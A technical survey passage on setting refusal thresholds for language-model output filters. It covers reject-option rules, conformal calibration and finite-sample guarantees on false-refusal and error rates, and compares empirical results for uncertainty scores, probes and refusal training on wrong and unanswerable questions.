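In Tortorella's problem, a program that diagnoses diabetes can call a patient diabetic or healthy, or it can decline to decide and send the patient for another test at extra cost. This takes two thresholds, with the rejected cases between them. Tortorella showed that a developer can find each threshold separately, from its own slope on the same ROC curve. Rejecting is worth the cost of the extra test only if the first slope is smaller than the second.

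Tortorella tried seven sets of penalties on the medical records of 768 women, and declining to diagnose some patients was worthwhile in three of them. With a penalty of 50 for missing diabetes and 25 for a false alarm, the program did best by giving every patient a diagnosis, positive or negative. With penalties eight times as large and everything else the same, it did best by declining to diagnose 70% of the diabetic and 57% of the healthy patients in the test set, which improved its average result from −40 to −26. A language-model filter that could pass doubtful responses to a human reviewer would also need two thresholds. *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves* (Santos-Pereira and Pires, 2005) later connected Tortorella's method with a generalised form of Chow's rule.

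### When the probabilities are wrong

Language models often misjudge their own chance of error. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate.

Suppose a model estimates its chance of error at 5% on chemistry questions and 15% on history questions, but the true rates are 30% and 15%. With a threshold of 10%, the filter refuses the history answers and shows the chemistry answers, which are twice as likely to be wrong. No single threshold on these estimates can refuse the chemistry answers and keep the history ones, but separate thresholds can, such as 3% for chemistry and 20% for history. Fumera and colleagues proposed using a separate threshold for each class of data and reported better results on satellite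 and aerial images.

Some errors in the probabilities don't do this damage. If every estimated chance of error were half the true value, the developer could compensate by halving the threshold.

### Four rules that need no costs

Few developers can say how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one dangerous response. They can instead fix the operating point in one of these ways:

- cap the false-refusal rate, and remove as many bad responses as the cap allows
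- cap the rejection rate
- cap the share of bad responses among those shown
- take the point where *T* − *F* is largest

The first is called the Neyman–Pearson rule, after the founders of a similar approach to hypothesis testing. The largest value of *T* − *F* is Youden's J, a measure from medical testing.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, proved that the second and third rules lead to the same kind of filter as Chow's. The best strategy under each rule is to refuse the responses with the highest expected loss and, if necessary, choose at random among those exactly at the threshold. The choice of rule therefore affects the filter's operating point on the curve, but not which score is best. When the base rate changes, the rules can lead to quite different operating points.

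Suppose the scores of good responses follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of bad responses follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) uses this pair of curves in a simulation. The table gives each rule's operating point when 20% of responses are bad and when 2% are. For comparison, the last row minimises total weighted error when a missed bad response counts four times as much as a wrongful refusal.

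| Rule | *F*, 20% bad | *T*, 20% bad | *F*, 2% bad | *T*, 2% bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse at most 10% of good responses | 10% | 76% | 10% | 76% |
| Refuse 20% of all responses | 7% | 71% | 19% | 87% |
| At most 5% of shown responses bad | 14% | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| Largest *T* − *F* | 16% | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| Lowest cost | 16% | 84% | 1% | 40% |

A cap on false refusals selects the same point at both base rates, because the false-refusal rate depends only on the scores of good responses. However, by the conversion formulas, 6.2% of the shown responses are bad in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

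A cap on total refusals makes sense if people review the withheld responses and can only handle so many. But if the developer always refuses as many responses as the cap allows, the filter has to refuse more good responses when bad ones become rare. In the example, the false-refusal rate rises from 7% to 19%. If bad responses instead rose to 40% of the total and the developer kept the same threshold, the filter would refuse 33% of all responses and overload the reviewers.

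Suppose that at most 5% of the responses shown may be bad. If only 2% of all responses were bad, the filter would meet this cap without refusing anything, and every bad response would be shown. If 40% were bad, it could meet the cap only by refusing 36% of good responses. If the threshold were left unchanged instead, 12% of the responses shown would be bad.

Youden's J implies a judgement about how bad a missed bad response is compared with a wrongful refusal. The gap between *T* and *F* is largest where the ROC curve has a slope of 1, and this point minimises expected loss only if *c*_m/*c*_f equals (1 − *b*)/*b*. If 20% of responses are bad, J therefore treats a miss as four times as bad as a wrongful refusal, which is why the last two rows agree there. If 2% are bad, it treats a miss as 49 times as bad. A developer who still thinks that four is right should then refuse 1% of good responses,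 not 16%.

A false-refusal cap is practical for safety filters because the developer needs only good responses to set the threshold. Good responses are plentiful, while dangerous ones are rare and change as attackers find new methods. However, meeting the cap does not ensure that the filter catches many bad responses. A filter with random scores can meet a 10% cap, but it will remove only 10% of bad responses.

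### Setting the threshold from calibration data

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a simple procedure for detecting outliers while limiting false alarms, and apply it to toxic online comments. To hold a filter to a false-refusal rate of at most α, a developer can use it as follows:

1. Collect *n* good responses that played no part in building the score.
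2. Score each of them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold at the score in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Refuse any new response whose score is above the threshold.

With 199 good calibration responses and a 10% cap on the false-refusal rate, the threshold is the 180th smallest score, because 200 × 0.9 = 180. Of those responses, 19 score above the threshold.

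If a new good response comes from the same source as the 199 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when they are all ranked by score. The filter refuses it only if it ranks in the top 20, so the probability of refusal is 20/200, or exactly 10%. This holds however good or bad the score is, and for any distribution of scores. If scores tie at the threshold, the filter shows all the tied responses, so the false-refusal rate can only be lower.

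A stricter cap requires more calibration responses, at least 99 for a cap of 1% and at least 999 for a cap of 0.1%. With a 1% cap and only 98 responses, the formula would set the threshold at the 99th smallest of 98 scores, which doesn't exist.

The 10% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. Any one set may give a threshold that is slightly too high or too low. For *n* = 199, the realised false-refusal rate follows a beta distribution with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so a rate of 8% or 12% would not be unusual. With 1,000 calibration responses, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider sufficient for most purposes, the standard deviation falls to just under 1 point.

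### A guarantee for the filter actually in use

A guarantee on the average false-refusal rate may not be enough for a developer who calibrates the filter once and then runs it for months. With 199 calibration responses and the 180th score as the threshold, the actual false-refusal rate has a 47% chance of exceeding 10%.

Tong and colleagues used the two bell curves to demonstrate the problem. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 observations each, and in each set chose the lowest threshold whose measured false-positive rate was no more than 5%. The true rate was below 5% in only about half of the sets. Averaging the measured rate over five parts of the data, a common precaution called cross-validation, did no better.

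They choose a higher threshold, using exact binomial probabilities. Suppose the true false-refusal rate at some threshold were 10%. We would then expect about 20 refusals among 199 good responses, and the chance of 12 or fewer would be 3.4%, while the chance of 13 or fewer would be 5.9%. A developer who wants to be 95% sure of meeting the cap should therefore choose the threshold that refuses 12 calibration responses, which is the 187th smallest score.

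The extra certainty lowers the removal rate in the bell-curve example from 76% to 69%, because the false-refusal rate now averages 6.5%, below the allowed rate. More data reduces this loss. With 1,000 good responses, the developer can let the filter refuse 84 of them, compared with 99 under the average guarantee.

The same calculation bounds the false-refusal rate when a sample contains no false refusals. If the true rate is *F*, the chance of no false refusals in *n* good responses is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *F* gives approximately 3/*n*. So after 300 good responses without a refusal, the developer can be 95% sure only that the rate is below 1%. For a cap of 5% with 95% confidence, Tong and colleagues give a minimum sample of 59 good responses. A cap of 0.1% would require 2,995.

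These guarantees require the calibration responses to be separate from the data used to develop the score. A probe will tend to give lower scores to the good responses it was trained on than to new ones. If the developer sets the threshold with those same training responses, it will be too low, and the filter will refuse too many new good responses. Tong and colleagues set aside half of the relevant data for this reason.

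Trying many versions of a filter causes a similar problem. If a developer tests twenty scores on the same calibration set and keeps the one that appears to work best, its result may be partly luck, and a guarantee calculated for one score chosen in advance no longer applies. The developer can choose the score on one set of responses and certify its threshold on another, or certify all twenty with a stricter error allowance for each, for instance 0.25% instead of 5%.

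### Guarantees on the errors that users see

When a filter targets wrong answers, developers often care more about the errors that get past it than about false refusals. They commonly measure these errors as a share of either the responses shown or all responses. In the 1,000-response table at the start, the filter showed 50 bad responses, which were 6.5% of the 770 shown and 5% of all 1,000. Similar-sounding methods can differ in which of these two rates they control.

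*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) limits the share of errors among the outputs shown. Its method, selection with guaranteed risk, searches for a threshold by repeatedly halving the range, which takes 13 steps with 5,000 labelled examples. Each step computes an exact binomial upper limit on the error rate, using one thirteenth of the permitted chance of failure, so that all 13 limits hold together with the promised probability.

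They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Their classifier was wrong on about 6.5% of the pictures when it had to label all of them. With the error rate limited to 1% and a 0.1% chance allowed of exceeding that limit, it labelled 78.6% of the test pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong. Jürgens and colleagues used the same method for identifying molecules, because a threshold that only just meets the target on held-out data can miss it on new data.

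Binary search works well if the error rate falls steadily as the threshold gets stricter, but the dips in an accuracy–rejection curve show that the error rate can sometimes rise. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* that the search may therefore fail to find a threshold that meets the target. The method still reports a valid upper limit on the error rate, so the developer can see whether that limit is above the target.

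*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids the difficulty by treating each threshold as a hypothesis to test. The developer starts by assuming that the threshold's error rate is above the limit, and accepts the threshold only if the data make this implausible. Suppose the limit is 5%, and at some threshold the filter lets through 200 calibration answers, 4 of them wrong. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of 4 or fewer errors would be 2.6%, which is low enough to pass a single test at the 5% level. But a developer who tests ten thresholds has ten chances to accept an unsafe one by luck. The simplest correction divides the 5% level by ten, so each threshold must pass at 0.5%, and this one fails at 2.6%.

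A better way is to fix the order of the tests in advance. The developer starts with a strict threshold and moves to looser ones, testing each at the full 5% level and stopping at the first failure. No further correction is necessary, because the first unsafe threshold has only a 5% chance of passing, and the developer goes beyond it only if it passes. The sequence can't start at the strictest threshold, where the filter shows so few answers that the threshold would fail the test even if all of them were correct. In their experiment on photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds at which fewer than 25 predictions remained.

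*Learn then Test* can also limit several rates at once, including the false-refusal rate. In one experiment, an image classifier had to reject pictures unlike those it had been trained on. Angelopoulos and colleagues capped wrongful rejections at 5%. The classifier gave each accepted picture a set of possible labels, and they capped the share of sets missing the right label at 1%. They allowed a 10% chance of exceeding either cap, and one version of the method did so exactly that often. It still rejected more than 99% of the unfamiliar pictures. A language-model developer could combine a false-refusal cap with a cap on errors among shown answers, or set separate caps for wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions, as Wagner does. If no threshold meets every cap, the method returns none.

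Wang, Duan and colleagues applied this approach to language models answering questions in *COIN*, which caps the share of wrong answers among those shown. COIN starts with a strict threshold and relaxes it as long as the exact binomial upper limit on the error rate stays within the cap. They also measured the share of correct answers that the filter keeps, which they call power and which equals 1 − *F*.

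On a multiple-choice test of common sense, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had a power of 0.85 when the cap was 15%, which was 0.36 higher than with an earlier method. It reached a power of 1 at a cap of 19%, but it could probably meet that cap without refusing any questions. The error rate levelled off at 16.5% when the cap was loose, presumably because the model was wrong that often with no filter.

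The power figures also depend on an unusual scoring rule. Wang and colleagues averaged power over 100 random splits of the data, counting it as zero in any split where the test error exceeded the cap. This probably explains the odd result that one model had a power of 0.92 with a cruder upper limit but only 0.79 with the exact limit. The cruder limit is always higher, so it can only make the threshold stricter and increase refusals. But with a stricter threshold, the test error exceeds the cap in fewer splits, so the average includes fewer zeros.

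Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues control the other rate, wrong answers shown as a share of all questions, or *b*(1 − *T*). Because the denominator is fixed, making the filter stricter can never raise this rate, which allows a simpler method. The developer picks the most permissive threshold at which the number of wrong answers shown, plus one, is at most α(*n* + 1). With 199 calibration questions and a cap of 5%, the filter may show at most 9 wrong answers. The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, though they also give versions that hold with high probability.

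A cap on this rate can allow a higher error rate among the answers that users see. If the filter refuses half of all questions and users see wrong answers to 5% of all questions, then 10% of the answers they see are wrong. A filter can also meet the cap by refusing nearly everything.

They tested this conformal abstention on Google's Gemini Pro. For each question, the model gave one main answer and ten randomly sampled ones, then judged how many of the ten agreed with the main answer. The filter refused if too few did. The error rate stayed within the cap on two sets of questions. When there were few calibration questions, simply choosing the threshold that met the cap on the calibration data sometimes led to an error rate above the cap. Counting agreements led to far fewer refusals than using the answer's probability on the set with longer answers, and the two methods did about equally well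 on the set with short answers.

Any such guarantee depends on the labels being correct. For the longer answers, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used the language model to label whether each answer matched the correct one, and found four mistakes when they checked 100 of these labels by hand. They calculated from this that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one on average, so a cap of 5% might mean a true rate of 10%.

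### When new responses differ from the calibration data

All these methods assume that new responses are *exchangeable* with the calibration data, meaning that shuffling the old and new responses together would not change their joint probability. A cap on the false-refusal rate needs this to hold only for the good responses, but a cap on errors among shown answers also needs it to hold for the bad responses and needs the base rate to stay the same.

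The methods with high-probability guarantees also require the calibration examples to be independent. A thousand responses from fifty long conversations provide less information about the false-refusal rate than a thousand from separate users, because responses in the same conversation tend to have similar scores.

A change of users or topics can push the overall false-refusal rate above the cap even if the rate for each kind of question stays the same. Take the safety filters that wrongly flagged 1.5% of MMLU's chemistry questions but 26% of GPQA's harder ones. If 2% of the questions on a chemistry service are like GPQA's and the rest are like MMLU's, the overall rate is 2.0%. If a university chemistry department starts using the service and the share of GPQA-like questions rises to 20%, the overall rate rises to 6.4%.

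A new language can change the scores themselves. A count of English hedge words will be zero for a response in Ukrainian, so a filter that relies on this count will never refuse Ukrainian responses. A score based on token probabilities may be higher in a language the model has seen less of. In the bell-curve example, if the scores of good responses went up by half a standard deviation, a threshold set for a 10% false-refusal rate would result in a rate of 22%. An update to the model can also change the scores, and would do so for all users.

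Even without any change, if one language supplied 10% of the good responses, a filter could meet a 10% cap on the false-refusal rate by refusing every good response in that language and none in the others. Angelopoulos and Bates give a similar example, in which a method with a 10% error rate makes all its errors in a group that is 10% of the population.

The remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group. This works if the filter can identify a response's group, which is easy when the groups are languages but hard when one group is, say, professional chemists. It also multiplies the data required. A developer who wants 1,000 good responses in each of twenty languages has to label 20,000.

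A developer who knows how the mix has changed can also reweight the old calibration data. Angelopoulos and Bates describe medical software calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults, when only 5% of real patients are infants. Each infant's score should count for a tenth as much as before, and each adult's for 1.9 times as much. This restores the guarantee only if, within each age group, the old and new patients are alike. In the chemistry example, reweighting would work if the department's questions were no harder than other GPQA-like questions.

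The mix often changes gradually, and nobody knows exactly how. A developer can then recalibrate on recent responses only, or give older ones less weight. Angelopoulos and Bates tried the first method on temperature forecasts, using data that changed abruptly partway through. Forecast ranges calibrated on a moving window of recent data soon returned to the intended accuracy and did better than ranges calibrated on all past data. They could not prove a guarantee here, because nobody can measure how much the weather has changed from one moment to the next.

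Discarding old data also makes the threshold less precise. If each calibration response counts 1% less than the one after it, the whole collection gives only as much precision as about 199 equally weighted responses, however large it grows. With a cap of 10%, the realised false-refusal rate would again have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

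## Experiments on wrong answers and unanswerable questions

A developer can set the false-refusal rate by choosing the threshold, but the removal rate at that setting depends on the uncertainty score. Researchers have compared how well different scores detect wrong answers and unanswerable questions, mostly with small open models. A score that works well for one often doesn't work for the other.

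### Wrong answers from Llama 2

Tomani and colleagues tested Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each size has a base version and a chat version, which Meta trained further on human ratings of its responses. The questions came from five sets: trivia (TriviaQA), science (SciQA), conversations about a supplied passage (CoQA), yes-or-no questions that take some reasoning (StrategyQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The table gives the AUROC for the chat version (random scores would get 0.5).

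| Questions | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy | Negative log-likelihood | Hedge words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SciQA | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| CoQA | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| StrategyQA | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Semantic entropy did best on the three sets that mostly ask for facts. Hedge words were useless there because Llama 2 was about as likely to write "perhaps" in a right answer as in a wrong one. Chat training made the model more confident and its sampled answers less varied, but it hardly changed the ranking. Semantic entropy averaged 0.68 over the five sets for the base model and 0.69 for the chat model.

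For TriviaQA, Tomani and colleagues also reported points on the accuracy–rejection curve. The chat model got 84.4% of the questions right with no filter. Refusing the 5% of answers with the highest semantic entropy raised accuracy on the remaining answers to 86.0%, and refusing 25% raised it to 92.6%. The conversion formulas turn these into operating points, shown here for 1,000 questions.

| Rejection rate | Retained accuracy | Wrong answers refused | Right answers refused |
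| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 86.0% | 23 of 156 (15%) | 27 of 844 (3%) |
| 25% | 92.6% | 100 of 156 (64%) | 150 of 844 (18%) |

At the stricter setting, the share of wrong answers among those shown falls from 15.6% to 7.4%. Refusing a quarter of all answers at random would remove only 39 of the 156 wrong ones. However, 150 of the 250 refused answers were correct. A perfect uncertainty score would have reached 100% accuracy by refusing only the 15.6% of answers that were wrong.

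On GSM8K, semantic entropy was slightly worse than random. One likely reason is that responses to mathematics problems are worked solutions, and two solutions that reach the same number by different steps can end up in different clusters. Much of the entropy would then come from the steps and little from the answer.

StrategyQA has a different difficulty, because a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, and no score can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) works out how much this limits the AUROC for scores based on how well a model's sampled answers agree. In its clearest case, Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, answered 38.6% of four-option science questions correctly. If it knew the answer to a share *K* of the questions and guessed the rest, then *K* + 0.25(1 − *K*) = 0.386, which gives *K* =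 0.181. Lucky guesses would then make up the other 0.205, or 53% of its right answers. At best, a score ranks every known answer above every wrong one and does no better than chance at ranking lucky guesses above wrong answers, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.47 + 0.53/2 = 0.735. The measured value of 0.605 looks less poor when compared with this maximum instead of 1.

The labels also affect the Llama 2 figures. Tomani and colleagues counted a response as correct if it contained the reference answer, and they checked 200 responses from each of two datasets by hand. On TriviaQA, people marked 87.5% as correct and the automatic rule marked 85.0%. On SciQA, the figures were 77.0% and 65.0%. At least a third of the SciQA responses that the rule marked wrong were therefore acceptable to people, and a filter would have got credit for refusing them.

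### Newer models and repeated errors

Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats across samples. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) measured how common these errors are on seven sets of questions and tasks. The share of wrong responses for which all samples had the same meaning ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on summaries of financial documents.

No threshold can refuse these responses without refusing everything, so the useful removal rate cannot exceed 61% on AmbigQA or 1% on the financial summaries. Token probabilities were still somewhat informative in this group, since the median token-level uncertainty was higher for wrong responses than for right ones on six of the seven sets.

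When samples do disagree, the disagreement can be a good score. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.92 for a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters and 0.94 for one with 32 billion, on questions from the same domain. On questions from outside it, the AUROCs were 0.81 and 0.83. Switching off the models' written reasoning raised all four, to between 0.87 and 0.96, but the improvement appeared on only three of the five individual data sets.

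With Llama 2, trivia was easy to filter and mathematics was not, but some results show the reverse. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) computed a score from preference graphs built in repeated trials, for models including DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Premier. On HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, the graphs barely changed between trials for any model, so the score was uninformative. On synthetic mathematics problems, the score separated right answers from wrong ones for every model. How easy a subject is to filter therefore depends on the score as well as the subject.

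The same threshold can also have different effects on different models. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested 13 models that return a probability for each answer option. Their AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.90. The table shows results for three of them after a filter kept only answers with a probability of at least 0.90.

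| Model | Answers kept | Errors among those kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JEV | 69% | 1.7% |
| Luna Decisions | 77% | 2.7% |
| Solar Decide Flash | 59% | 12.8% |

Solar Decide Flash kept the fewest answers and had the most errors among those it kept. JEV's probabilities closely matched its accuracy. The answers it kept had an average probability of 98.2%, and 98.3% of them were right. A developer who switched from JEV to Solar Decide Flash without recalibrating would get more than seven times the error rate.

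A stronger model doesn't help if a different model produces the confidence score. *Knowing When Not to Answer* tests six models, including GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each breaks a scientific claim or question into conditions, and a small separate model checks each condition against the evidence and produces the confidence score. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts, refusing the 20% of answers with the lowest confidence raised the error rate for all six models. For GPT-5.2, it rose from 65.0% to 65.6% because the filter removed 19% of the wrong answers and 21% of the right ones. The error rate fell only at higher rejection rates.

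On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the same filter cut the error rate from about 60% to 51%. When the researchers switched off the evidence check, the system defaulted to a noncommittal verdict for every claim and scored 100%. Every claim in the test must therefore have had that label, so the test is a poor guide to how the filter would do on a mixture of labels.

### Adding a correctness probe

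A probe reads the hidden state rather than the variety of the samples, so it might catch errors that semantic entropy misses. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They took 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (open-ended medical questions). They split each 1,000 into 700 for training, 150 for setting the threshold and 150 for testing.

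The probe predicts from the hidden state, before the model starts to answer, whether the answer will be right. A second small classifier combines the probe's output with the semantic entropy. For Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, many right and wrong answers had a semantic entropy of zero, but the probe gave them a wide range of scores, often higher for the wrong ones. Combining the probe's output with the entropy raised the AUROC for that model from 0.84 to 0.91.

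Phillips and colleagues also measured how far each filter missed its target error rate. For each target, they chose the most permissive threshold that met it on the 150 calibration questions, then compared the target with the error rate on the test questions. The table averages their results over the four models. The miss is in percentage points and is also averaged over targets from 5% to 30%.

| Questions | AUROC, entropy alone | AUROC, entropy and probe | Miss, entropy alone | Miss, entropy and probe |
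| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.84 | 8 | 5 |
| BioASQ | 0.76 | 0.74 | 11 | 16 |
| MedicalQA | 0.70 | 0.69 | 41 | 49 |

Adding the probe to semantic entropy raised the AUROC in only 5 of the 12 pairings of model and question set, and reduced the miss in 5. These results don't support Phillips and colleagues' conclusion that the combination generally improves on entropy alone. The clear gains came from adding the probe to scores that take less compute. On TriviaQA, for example, adding it to the length-normalised negative log-likelihood raised the average AUROC from 0.65 to 0.81, but the probe alone reached 0.80.

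The training procedure may partly explain this. The second classifier was trained on the same 700 questions as the probe. The probe looks more accurate on those questions than it really is, so the second classifier may have given it too much weight. Phillips and colleagues mention this as a mild bias.

When a filter refused every question, Phillips and colleagues counted the model's error rate without a filter, so the largest misses don't mean that users saw that many extra errors. For Qwen3 4B on BioASQ, adding the probe raised the miss from 20 to 39 points. The model was wrong on 60% of those questions, so a filter that refused everything at every target would have missed by about 42 points. The combined filter must therefore have refused everything at most targets, where it was useless but showed users no wrong answers.

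Some filters missed their error targets by a dangerous margin. With Ministral 8B on BioASQ, filters based on entropy alone let through many more wrong answers than the strict targets allowed. Such misses are likely when the threshold is chosen without a safety margin. Suppose the target is 5% and a filter accepts 20 of the 150 calibration answers, and one of those 20 is wrong. The filter meets the target exactly, but the 95% upper confidence limit on its true error rate is 22%.

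### A threshold or training to refuse

Training a model to refuse is the main alternative to using a threshold, but the two are hard to compare fairly because the trained model has only one operating point. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, 2026) set the filter's threshold so that it answered the same share of questions as the trained model, then compared the error rates among the answers.

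They also split the difference into two parts, the choice of which questions to refuse and the change in accuracy on the rest. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a filter refuses 30 questions, 24 of which the model got wrong. That leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, or 23%. Now suppose a model trained to refuse also turns down 30 questions, 24 of which the original model got wrong. If training also corrected a net five of the remaining answers, there are 11 errors in 70, or 16%. The trained model has a lower error rate even though it is no better at choosing what to refuse.

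Zhang and colleagues tested TruthRL, a training method that rewards a right answer with 1, a refusal with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. On average, 84.3% of TruthRL's refusals were of questions that the original model had got wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a filter using semantic entropy on the original model, and 59.5% for one using a simpler score, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Most of TruthRL's advantage over the semantic-entropy filter came from answering more questions correctly.

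In the experiments, the models were trained for accuracy alone before a filter was added. The tests covered three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, each with 3,610 to 11,313 test questions. The filter was compared with TruthRL, with R-Tuning, which teaches a model to add whether it is sure of its answer, and with UCPO, which adjusts the reward for refusing during training. The table gives average error rates among the answers that were not withheld. Within each row, the error rates in all three columns are for the same share of questions answered.

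| Trained method | Its error rate | Probe filter on the original model | Probe filter after accuracy training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Even without accuracy training, the filter beat R-Tuning and UCPO. Zhang and colleagues also ran 27 comparisons with TruthRL, using three settings of the reward for refusal. The filter with accuracy training had the lower error rate in 17 of them, and its average advantage was 1.5 percentage points. This narrow advantage came entirely from Qwen3 8B, the one model built for reasoning, where it was 5 points. On the other two models, the filter was 0.3 points worse on average. Another language model judged the answers. In checks of 100 answers at a time, it disagreed with people on 8 to 10, mostly by marking right answers as wrong. It did this about equally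 often for both methods, so the comparison is probably fair even if the error rates are too high.

The threshold filter is easier to control than a reward for refusing. When Zhang and colleagues set TruthRL's reward for refusing to −1, the same as for a wrong answer, the model answered nearly every question. Raising the reward for refusing to −0.9 sharply reduced the share of questions answered, but raising it further changed little.

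As a side effect, accuracy training often made Llama 3.1 8B's own confidence signals, including semantic entropy, worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A probe refitted after the training held up much better. A developer who trains a model further should therefore refit the probe as well as recalibrate the threshold.

### Hedge words and unanswerable questions

All the questions in those comparisons had answers. To test unanswerable questions, Tomani and colleagues used SelfAware, which pairs five kinds of unanswerable questions with the most similar answerable ones. The ranking reversed on this dataset, and hedge words did better than the statistical scores. For the Llama 2 chat model, hedge words had an AUROC of 0.75, while semantic entropy, the best of the three statistical scores, had 0.60. The gap was smaller for the base model, with 0.69 for hedge words and 0.64 for predictive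 entropy.

Responses to unanswerable questions contained 4.8 hedge words on average, compared with 1.7 for answerable ones. A threshold that refused 10% of the answerable questions also refused nearly 50% of the unanswerable ones.

Tomani and colleagues describe this as avoiding half of the hallucinations, but they label the question rather than the response. Refusing therefore counts as a success even when the model's reply is sound, such as a reply that Einstein probably had no preference because the iPhone did not exist in his lifetime.

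The share of unanswerable questions that a filter refuses does not determine the share of invented answers it removes. Suppose a model responds to 100 unanswerable questions, explaining in 40 responses that there is no answer and inventing one in the other 60. If the filter refuses 50 of the 100 responses, it removes between 10 (17%) and 50 (83%) of the invented answers, depending on how many of the 40 correct explanations it also refuses.

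The lower end seems more likely, because a response that admits doubt tends to contain hedge words. A flat statement that Einstein preferred the black model has none, so the filter would refuse it last. The test does show that hedge words help to detect unanswerable *questions*. To find out how many hallucinations the filter prevents, someone would have to label the responses.

The share of refusals that are correct also depends on the base rate of unanswerable questions. If 2% of a service's questions were unanswerable, 1,000 questions would include 20 of them. The filter would refuse 10 of those 20 and 98 of the 980 answerable ones, so only about one refusal in eleven would be correct.

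Tomani and colleagues also compared unanswerable questions with answerable ones that the chat model got wrong. Hedge words still separated the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.72, while the statistical scores did slightly worse than chance. The model used an average of 1.9 hedge words when it was wrong, hardly more than the 1.7 it used for answerable questions in general. Its hedging seems to have depended on the kind of question rather than on whether it knew the answer.

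### What the wording of a question gives away

Some kinds of question can be recognised without knowing the answer. Wagner trained a simple classifier on SelfAware using only the words in each question, with no language model, and it reached an AUROC of 0.87. SelfAware draws its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, and the unanswerable ones are often philosophical, so their vocabulary differs. The classifier learned from labelled examples and the hedge-word count did not, but the classifier's result still means that the 0.75 for hedge words could come from the topic alone.

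Wagner's main experiment compares answer confidence with a probe on the hidden state at the end of the question, in five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Wagner measured answer confidence by the average log-probability of a short answer and the entropy of its first token. The same type of classifier was trained on the confidence measures and on the hidden state, using 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions for most models.

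Answer confidence predicted whether an answer to an answerable question was right, with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.84. It was much worse at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67, and the largest model had the lowest value. Wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions had about the same confidence, which agrees with the Llama 2 result for the statistical scores. The probe separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly.

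Because wording alone does so well on SelfAware, Wagner repeated the test on CREPE, a set of questions that people posted on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions rest on a false premise. The questions with and without a false premise come from the same forum and period, and Wagner used 500 of each.

| Score | AUROC on SelfAware | AUROC on CREPE |
| --- | --- | --- |
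| Answer confidence | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model if it can answer | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Words in the question | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Probe on the hidden state | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

Every result was worse on CREPE, and the probe lost most of its apparent skill. A simpler probe, based on the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups, still reached 0.74 to 0.78. Probes trained on SelfAware also worked to some extent on CREPE, at 0.65 to 0.70, so they had learned more than SelfAware's vocabulary.

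An AUROC of about 0.7 is of little practical use. Wagner set a threshold so that, with 95% confidence, a model would answer at most 15% of the questions with false premises. Four of the five models passed this test, but their false-refusal rates on sound questions were between 75% and 91%.

These results make very high removal rates on SelfAware hard to interpret. In *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), Llama 3 8B declined between 98% and 99.7% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions after being trained to refuse by each of three methods, and 15% with an uncertainty-based method. The trained models may have recognised the style of the questions. A removal rate alone also can't show whether a method is good, since a model that refuses everything scores 100%.

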